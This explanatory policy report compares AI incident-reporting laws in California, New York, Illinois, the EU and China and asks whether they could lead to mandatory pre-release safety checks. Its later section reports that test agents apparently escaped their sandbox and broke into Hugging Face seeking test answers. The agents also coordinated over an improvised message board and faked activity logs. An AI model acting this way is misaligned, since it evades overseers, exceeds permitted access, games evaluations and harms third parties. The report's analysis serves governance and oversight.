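# From AI Incident Reporting to Mandatory Safety Requirements Before Release

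## What incident reporting and pre-market safety requirements are

Incident reporting and pre-market safety requirements are duties that governments place on companies whose products can hurt people. When something goes wrong, a reporting duty requires whoever knows about it to tell an authority. A company has to meet pre-market requirements before it sells or releases the product.

Medicine has both incident reporting and pre-market safety requirements. In the United States, a manufacturer must supply trial results that prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe enough to sell before the FDA will approve it. Once the drug is on sale, a doctor whose patient reacts badly to it can report the reaction through the FDA's MedWatch scheme without having to prove that the drug caused it.

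Governments have done more to require incident reporting for AI models than to require approval before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, compares laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. But no US federal law requires a risk evaluation before a model's release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (December 2026), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a law. Whether reporting could lead to a safety requirement before release depends on what each duty demands, and both duties use the same terms.

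### Basic terms

Harm is actual injury or damage, such as a hurt person, a power cut or a violation of someone's rights. A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, as *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The risk is greater if the plant is in a crowded district, because the same explosion would do more damage.

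The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It also uses "hazard" in a narrower sense, to mean an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Laws and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts near harm. The EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's "critical safety incident" mostly does too, but it also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is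 hurt. The choice of definition affects what researchers can count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents from three public databases, left out events without harm.

Older safety regimes cover near misses. The US nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that never came close to hurting anyone, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). International aviation rules call for investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

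An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Developers can run evaluations before release, and a pre-market requirement would rely heavily on them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the weakness of evaluations is that they cover the failures testers thought of, in controlled settings, while real users and attackers produce others.

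A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it.

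### A ladder of duties

Several duties lie between a voluntary report and a licence. They differ in who makes the decision and in who has to prove what. From lightest to heaviest, they are:

1. Voluntary reporting. Anyone who learns of an incident may report it, and nobody has to. The reporter decides whether to come forward and has nothing to prove. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor goes further down this road and collects most of its cases from news reports.

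2. Mandatory reporting. The law decides which events a company must report and how quickly, although the company usually makes the first judgement about whether an event qualifies. It has to supply the facts of the event. It does not have to show that its product is safe.

3. Published safety plans. The developer publishes a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, and the law holds the developer to it. The developer decides most of what goes into the plan, so an authority that wants to punish a breach has to prove that the company broke its own promises or misled the public about them.

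4. Advance notification. The developer tells an authority about a planned training run or release before it happens. The developer still decides whether to go ahead, and it has to prove nothing beyond the accuracy of its notice. The authority gains time to ask questions.

5. Assessment against a set standard. A legislature, regulator or standards body decides what counts as safe enough, and the developer has to show that its system meets that standard. The EU calls this a conformity assessment and uses it for "high-risk" AI systems. Depending on the rules, the maker or an outside body does the checking.

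6. Independent verification. A body that the developer does not control examines the developer's safety claims and decides whether the evidence supports them. The developer has to open its models and records to that body. A bad finding need not block the release.

7. Approval. An authority decides whether the product may go out, and the developer has to convince it. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the authority makes no decision, the product stays off the market.

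The biggest step is from advance notification to assessment against a standard. The developer must then show the authority that it meets requirements already set out in writing, rather than just provide information. California's law does not go that far. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep to their plans. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

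Under a stop power, the developer may release its model unless the authority intervenes, and the authority normally has to give grounds for intervening. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft of this kind in September 2026, which would let the federal government block unsafe models. The difference between a stop power and an approval rule matters most when nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, because a stop power then allows the model onto the market while an approval rule keeps it off.

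### Why "before the market" is hard to define for AI

A regulator can require a check before a drug is first sold. The EU AI Act follows the same pattern, defining "placing on the market" as making a system or model available in the Union for the first time. SB 53 uses "deploy", which means giving a third party access to a model for use, modification or copying, unless that access is mainly for development or evaluation.

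AI developers, however, use their models internally long before customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model inside the company may also read private code, change experimental programs and start training runs, which outside customers could not let it do. The paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. A check just before public release therefore comes late if the concern is that a model might escape its developer's control.

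Existing laws cover companies' internal use of AI unevenly. Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most working internal models, because a company normally has to build a model into a larger system before staff can use it, and the Act's preamble treats a model inside such a system as on the market. In California, large developers must describe how they review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the statute does not define.

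Online services also let a company release a model in stages, first to staff, then to chosen partners, then to everyone. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in late June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few "trusted partners" at the US government's request, and that officials approved each partner's access individually. Under SB 53, such a release would count as deployment unless the partners had the model mainly to develop or test it. If "the market" means the general public, however, the model had not yet reached it.

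Updates can make a safety assessment out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do things that the January tests never covered, although no single change looked important. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides which modifications are substantial under its own safety plan. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar gap, because the developer judges whether a change has undermined its earlier safety justification. A stricter law could require a new assessment after every change, but assessors could not keep up with daily changes.

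### Why people link reporting to later requirements

Incident reporting is linked to pre-market safety requirements partly because a regulator cannot write a good standard for failures that nobody has described. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that preceded SB 53, argue that regulators can learn of new dangers from reports without anyone having to list them in advance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. They present SB 53 as a way out because it requires companies to produce evidence for later policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* interprets the law the same way. The argument is sound if companies do report, but Bommasani and colleagues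 cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

Reporting can also build a competent authority. An agency that reads, sorts and follows up reports for several years acquires staff who understand the technology and know whom to call at each company. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. It is less clear that the staff's skills carry over to assessing models before release. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports under SB 53 and can pass them to other parts of government, but judging whether an unreleased model is safe is a different job from reading about an accident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

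The remaining reason is publicity. Voters and legislators respond to failures they have heard about, and Sidhu and colleagues note that public incident databases put outside pressure on developers to keep their standards up. A reporting law adds more pressure when more of the reporting becomes public. SB 53 makes rather little of it public, because it exempts individual incident reports from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, without names, for the legislature and the governor.

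Even if all three effects are strong, no step leads automatically to the next. Bommasani and colleagues call reporting systems "a starting point for regulation" and add that such systems need not lead to further requirements. Belfield was more hopeful in 2024. In Belfield's sketch, companies first notify the government of large training runs. Regulators later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they may approve the run itself and then the release. Belfield expected the structures already in place to create pressure to close loopholes. President Trump revoked one of those structures, a 2023 US executive order on AI safety testing, in January 2025.

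The current federal scheme is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The same section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

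Governments and companies also don't move through these stages in order. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits but remains self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In June of that year, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, Gao reports. The department acted under trade law, without a licensing system for AI.

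## What AI incident reporting laws require

As of December 2026, California is the only US state with an AI incident reporting duty in force. Duties in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU imposes two duties, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. China relies mainly on its general rules for cybersecurity and online content. Deadlines range from one hour to 15 days, but the laws differ more in which events must be reported.

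### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the duty on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does.)
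2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

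These thresholds are high enough that a thief could copy all the weights of a frontier model and the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The statute's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which covers stolen weights even if they lead only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report.

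The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute requires the state's reporting form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it has fixed. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

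Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report with another part of government. The statute neither requires the office to investigate nor authorizes it to order a repair.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer is "large", meaning it has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the statute sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

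### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and the Illinois law copy California's list of four reportable events almost word for word. A developer with nothing to report in California will therefore usually have nothing to report in the other two states.

New York's deadline, however, is much shorter than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's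 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives 72 hours from a reasonable belief. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

New York developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two channels into that office. Developers and the public can use one to report incidents. Large developers will use the other to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which California and Illinois also collect. Illinois developers will send each incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. New York, Illinois and California all exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests. In New York and Illinois, penalties apply only to large developers and reach $1 million for a first violation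 and $3 million for later ones.

New York and Illinois also went further than California in linking reports to later rules. New York's office may adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident. From January 2028, it must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Illinois's agency must do the same from January 2029. California's annual summary need only contain anonymised information about incidents, and a separate state department advises the legislature on updating the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. None of the three legislatures has to act on the advice it receives.

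Of the three, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. They cover the section of the law on safety plans, which includes procedures for identifying incidents, but the duty to report an incident is in a different section. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company has a good procedure without checking whether it reported every incident it should have.

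All three laws let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, once the state has designated that rule. Developers would not have to send California a copy of the federal report, but they would have to send New York one when they file it federally. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

### The EU's two duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometrics, to report a "serious incident". The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of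 EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It says that many of these terms are vague or undefined and that industry has criticised them. One death or serious injury is enough to require a report, even if the incident did not put 50 people at risk.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of an AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

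Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Since the 2026 amendments, some go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Companies in this group must report directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

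The European Union's *Article 73* requires a national authority that receives a report to take appropriate measures within seven days under the EU's general product-safety rules. Those measures can include withdrawing a dangerous product from sale. California's statute has no comparable step. Article 73 requires some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

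The European Union's *Article 73* came into force on August 2, 2026, the day most of the rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply. But in July the EU postponed those rules through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. On paper, the duty to report has begun before the main rules for the systems it covers. A provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply. That seems the more natural reading, but a cautious company would report anyway.

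Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

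The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reports under Article 55. The Act itself gives no number of days. Signatories promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks, stolen weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, even if nobody is hurt.

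Under both duties, the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Member states set the penalties for breaching Article 73. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches Article 55 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's general cybersecurity reporting rules took effect on November 1, 2025. They apply to "network operators", a term that covers almost any company running an online service in mainland China. An incident can result from an attack, a software fault, human error or several other causes, so the rules apply whether or not an AI system is involved. Operators must report incidents that an official scale grades as "relatively major" or worse. These include leaks of more than one million people's personal information and direct losses of more than 5 million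 yuan.

Most companies must report an incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must report to their sector's authority and the police within one hour. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the operator must send a fuller account of its causes, the damage, the repairs and the lessons. This is much more than California requires. The Cybersecurity Law and related laws set the fines.

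The 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require a provider that discovers its service producing illegal content to stop it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and "illegal content" includes political speech that would be lawful elsewhere, so these reports may reveal little about dangerous capabilities.

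### The laws side by side

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Four critical safety incidents, mostly requiring injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
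| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, as in California | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
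| EU Article 73 (formally from August 2, 2026; main high-risk rules from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | Authorities must protect confidential information | Set by member states |
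| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China's cybersecurity rules (in force) | Network operators | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office, or sector authority and police | No duty to publish reports | Set by the Cybersecurity Law and related laws |

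### One incident under each law

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent runs on a frontier model that the developer already sells in the United States and Europe. During the test, the agent finds a flaw in the test environment, gets onto the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies 40,000 customer records. The developer notices the next day. Nobody is hurt, and the data goes no further. The case is invented, but Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases.

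In California, the developer probably has nothing to report. Nobody died or was injured, and the loss is far below a billion dollars. The event could still be reportable if the agent deceived the developer. The statute does not apply if the agent only used a software flaw, but if it also falsified its logs to hide what it did, the developer has to decide whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exemption for tests would probably not help, because the developer designed this test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the developer makes the first judgement, and outsiders would have trouble challenging a decision they don't know about. The state might still learn of the event from the developer's next summary of its internal risk assessments, if the developer assessed it.

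New York and Illinois would reach the same result from January. The shorter deadline matters only if the event qualifies.

Article 73 does not apply either, because an agent in a developer's test environment is not a high-risk system on the market. It could apply to a recruitment system that did the same thing after December 2027. Copying applicants' personal data might breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the provider would then have 15 days to report.

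A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice probably has to report within five days, because the agent carried out a cyberattack. The developer could dispute whether the breach was "serious". It would have a better argument if the model were still in development, since the Act's definition excludes such models.

Under China's cybersecurity rules, a breach of 40,000 records is too small to require a report by itself. If the agent had copied two million people's records from a Chinese company, the company, as the network's operator, would have had to report the breach. The agent developer's duty is less clear, and China's rules on generative AI would not apply to an internal test.

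The company that lost the data may have its own duty to report the theft. If its customers are in the EU, data-protection law generally gives it 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority of a breach that puts them at risk. The company might not know that an AI agent was responsible, so its report could be prompt and accurate without mentioning AI, while the developer who knows the cause does not have to report it to anyone.

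### Reporting in twenty other jurisdictions

Many governments without a frontier developer of their own depend on borrowed duties of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. It included only jurisdictions hosting no company that had trained a model above California's computing-power threshold. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below that threshold.

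The researchers read laws, official guidance, codes of practice, strategies and draft legislation, and coded each relevant provision separately. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rules of a given type, they recorded that as a finding. Local experts helped check the results, which cover the period up to July 30, 2026.

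Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, eleven had at least one in every area, and only five had more than one in every area. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The study found that reporting duties mostly use channels from older regimes, such as data protection and financial supervision. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

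A reporting duty borrowed from an older law falls on whoever that law already covered. A bank whose AI system fails may have to tell its financial supervisor, because the supervisor already regulates the bank's technology. The model's developer, perhaps in another country, may have no duty to report. Schwab and colleagues find that, across their sample, duties fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms much more than on developers. Borrowing has the advantage that the authority and its procedures already exist, but each authority sees only the failures in its own sector. If one faulty model causes trouble at a bank, a hospital and a shop, three regulators may each record a small local problem.

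Places that have frontier developers also have gaps in their reporting laws. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that neither law provides a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually, requires reports of near misses, or lets an incident be escalated because its harm would be irreversible. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found similar weaknesses when they used public information to assess 24 countries for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

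### The OECD's common format

Two countries that both receive incident reports may still be unable to combine them. The OECD tried to fix this in February 2025 with a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, including the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the sector and the AI system involved. Only seven are mandatory, so a country can adopt those and adapt the rest to its own law. The OECD based the framework partly on the AI Incident Database and its own portal for product recalls.

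The framework is voluntary, but it has had some influence. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that the EU seeks to align its approach to Article 73 with it. In the September 2025 draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) promises alignment "wherever possible" and leaves out Article 55 reports on general-purpose models. California requires much less detail than the OECD's list. If the state asked for more on its form, its reports would be easier to compare with Europe's. This would not cause the escaped agent to be reported, because a common form only collects events that a law requires someone to report or that someone reports voluntarily.

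## What incident reports reveal about risk and what they miss

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Other developers and regulators learned a good deal from the public accounts, but none of those accounts came from California's reporting law. Incident reports are good evidence of what went wrong but much poorer evidence of how often things go wrong or how bad they could get. Anyone setting a safety standard also needs to know that frequency and potential severity.

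### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced, and meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and no human had directed it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

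Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

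OpenAI had earlier clues. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so the state can't expect a report until the developer's own monitoring has caught the incident.

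Even prompt discovery of the breach would probably not have led to a report in California. Nobody was hurt, so only SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer could have applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that the agents arguably deceived OpenAI. The rule also requires the incident to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and they doubt that the breach did.

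State officials came to the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to a transcript from CalMatters. About two weeks later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. This finding strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had risen.

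Before SB 53 passed, legislators chose to narrow it by limiting some of its categories to events that actually cause harm, according to a September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The state has since announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The public depends on what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and the two groups agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

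### What reports can show

An incident report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody was testing for. During OpenAI's test of hacking skill, agents working on separate tasks cooperated by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. OpenAI is now building more isolated test environments and using more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning.

Several reports together can point to a common cause. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Snow told legislators that no human attacker was involved in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, and that the companies were training or testing the systems themselves. One escape might be bad luck or one company's mistake, but escapes at three companies suggest that test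 environments in general are too weak for the models inside them, which is a problem a regulator could write a rule to address.

Reports also cover what happens after release. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a released model may turn out to have abilities nobody expected. A duty to report may also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average.

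### Why a count of reports does not measure danger

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of two models fails more often. Comparing the number of reports is not enough. The regulator also needs to know what share of events people report and how much they use each model:

true rate = reports ÷ (share of events reported × amount of use)

Dividing by the share reported gives an estimate of how many events there were. Dividing by use turns that into a rate. Here are two invented models:

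| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 200 million | 50 million |
| Reports per million tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of events reported | 60% | 10% |
| Estimated events | 200 | 300 |
| True rate per million tasks | 1 | 6 |

Suppose Model A has four times as many incident reports as Model B, but is also used four times as much, so their reported incident rates are equal. A's developer monitors its model closely and reports 60% of incidents, while B's developer misses or withholds 90%. A's true incident rate is then a sixth of B's. A regulator that relied on raw counts would investigate A instead of B, and both developers would learn that close monitoring makes an investigation more likely.

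Usually nobody knows what share of events is reported. If B's developer reported 60% of events, its true rate would be one per million tasks, the same as A's. If it reported 5%, the rate would be 12 per million. Reporting shares in other fields vary widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. They also cite a European Commission poll in which only 10% of consumers who had a problem with a product told a government agency. A hundred reports would mean about 110 events if 91% were reported, and 1,000 if 10% were.

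Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents went unreported by comparing two independent sources. Suppose company reports record 60 incidents, a public hotline records 40, and 20 appear in both. The companies caught half of the hotline's incidents, so they probably caught about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 120. This method works badly for AI at present because the sources are not independent. Public databases often pick up an incident only after the company has announced it.

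An absence of reports is even harder to interpret. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others did not mean that their models had never escaped. By August 10, Meta had disclosed an incident. At that day's hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not mention any reports. An empty portal could mean that there were no critical incidents, or that companies were breaking the law. If the law leaves out a type of event, no events of that type are reported under it, however many occur, so the regulator can't use the reports to estimate their number.

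Developers hold figures on use, but California's reporting form does not have to include a field for them. The regulator would also have to choose a sensible unit of use. An agent that works alone for eight hours has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot answering one question, so counting each as one task would unfairly inflate the agent's incident rate.

The formula also assumes that the AI caused every event in the reports. If investigators found that Model A had caused only half of the events blamed on it, its rate would fall to 0.5 per million. People can also miss AI's role in an event that it did cause. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but many victims won't have the logs or expertise to tell. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier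 model.

Incident reports are least useful for estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe struck at random, once a year on average. There would still be a 5% chance of going three years without one. By the usual 95% standard, three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, which is not reassuring if the event would kill thousands of people. Because models change, even that limit may not apply to new ones. A regulator worried about such events has to rely on evaluations and on arguments about what a model could do.

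### A test of AI incidents against the rules

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, published in May, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used incident reports to look for signs that companies do what rules call for after release. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept the relevant ones from 2020 to 2026. They removed scams, deliberate misuse, pure misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

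They then coded each incident against nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The coding was automatic, using keywords in the reports and details such as who had detected the problem. Words about a recall or shutdown, for example, counted as evidence that the company had withdrawn the system.

In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release. Where the Act's reporting duty was relevant, 82.9% of incidents showed no sign of a report. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, though mostly in reaction to harm or outside pressure. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Of those 24, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents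 that outsiders found.

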